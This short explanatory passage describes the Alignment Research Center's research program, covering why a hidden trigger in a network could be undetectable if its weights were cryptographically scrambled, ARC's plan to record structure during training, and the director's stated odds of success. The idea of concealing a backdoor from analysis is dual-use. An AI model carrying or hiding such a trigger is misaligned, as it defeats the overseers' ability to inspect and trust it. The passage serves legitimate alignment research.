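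A hidden trigger may be even harder. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its outputs. If someone had scrambled a network's weights this way, no analysis of the finished network would reveal a trigger. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, recording structure as it appears, but this won't help anyone who receives a finished model.

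In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director describes the plan as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which the director thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, which the director gives less than even odds. The director also gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.
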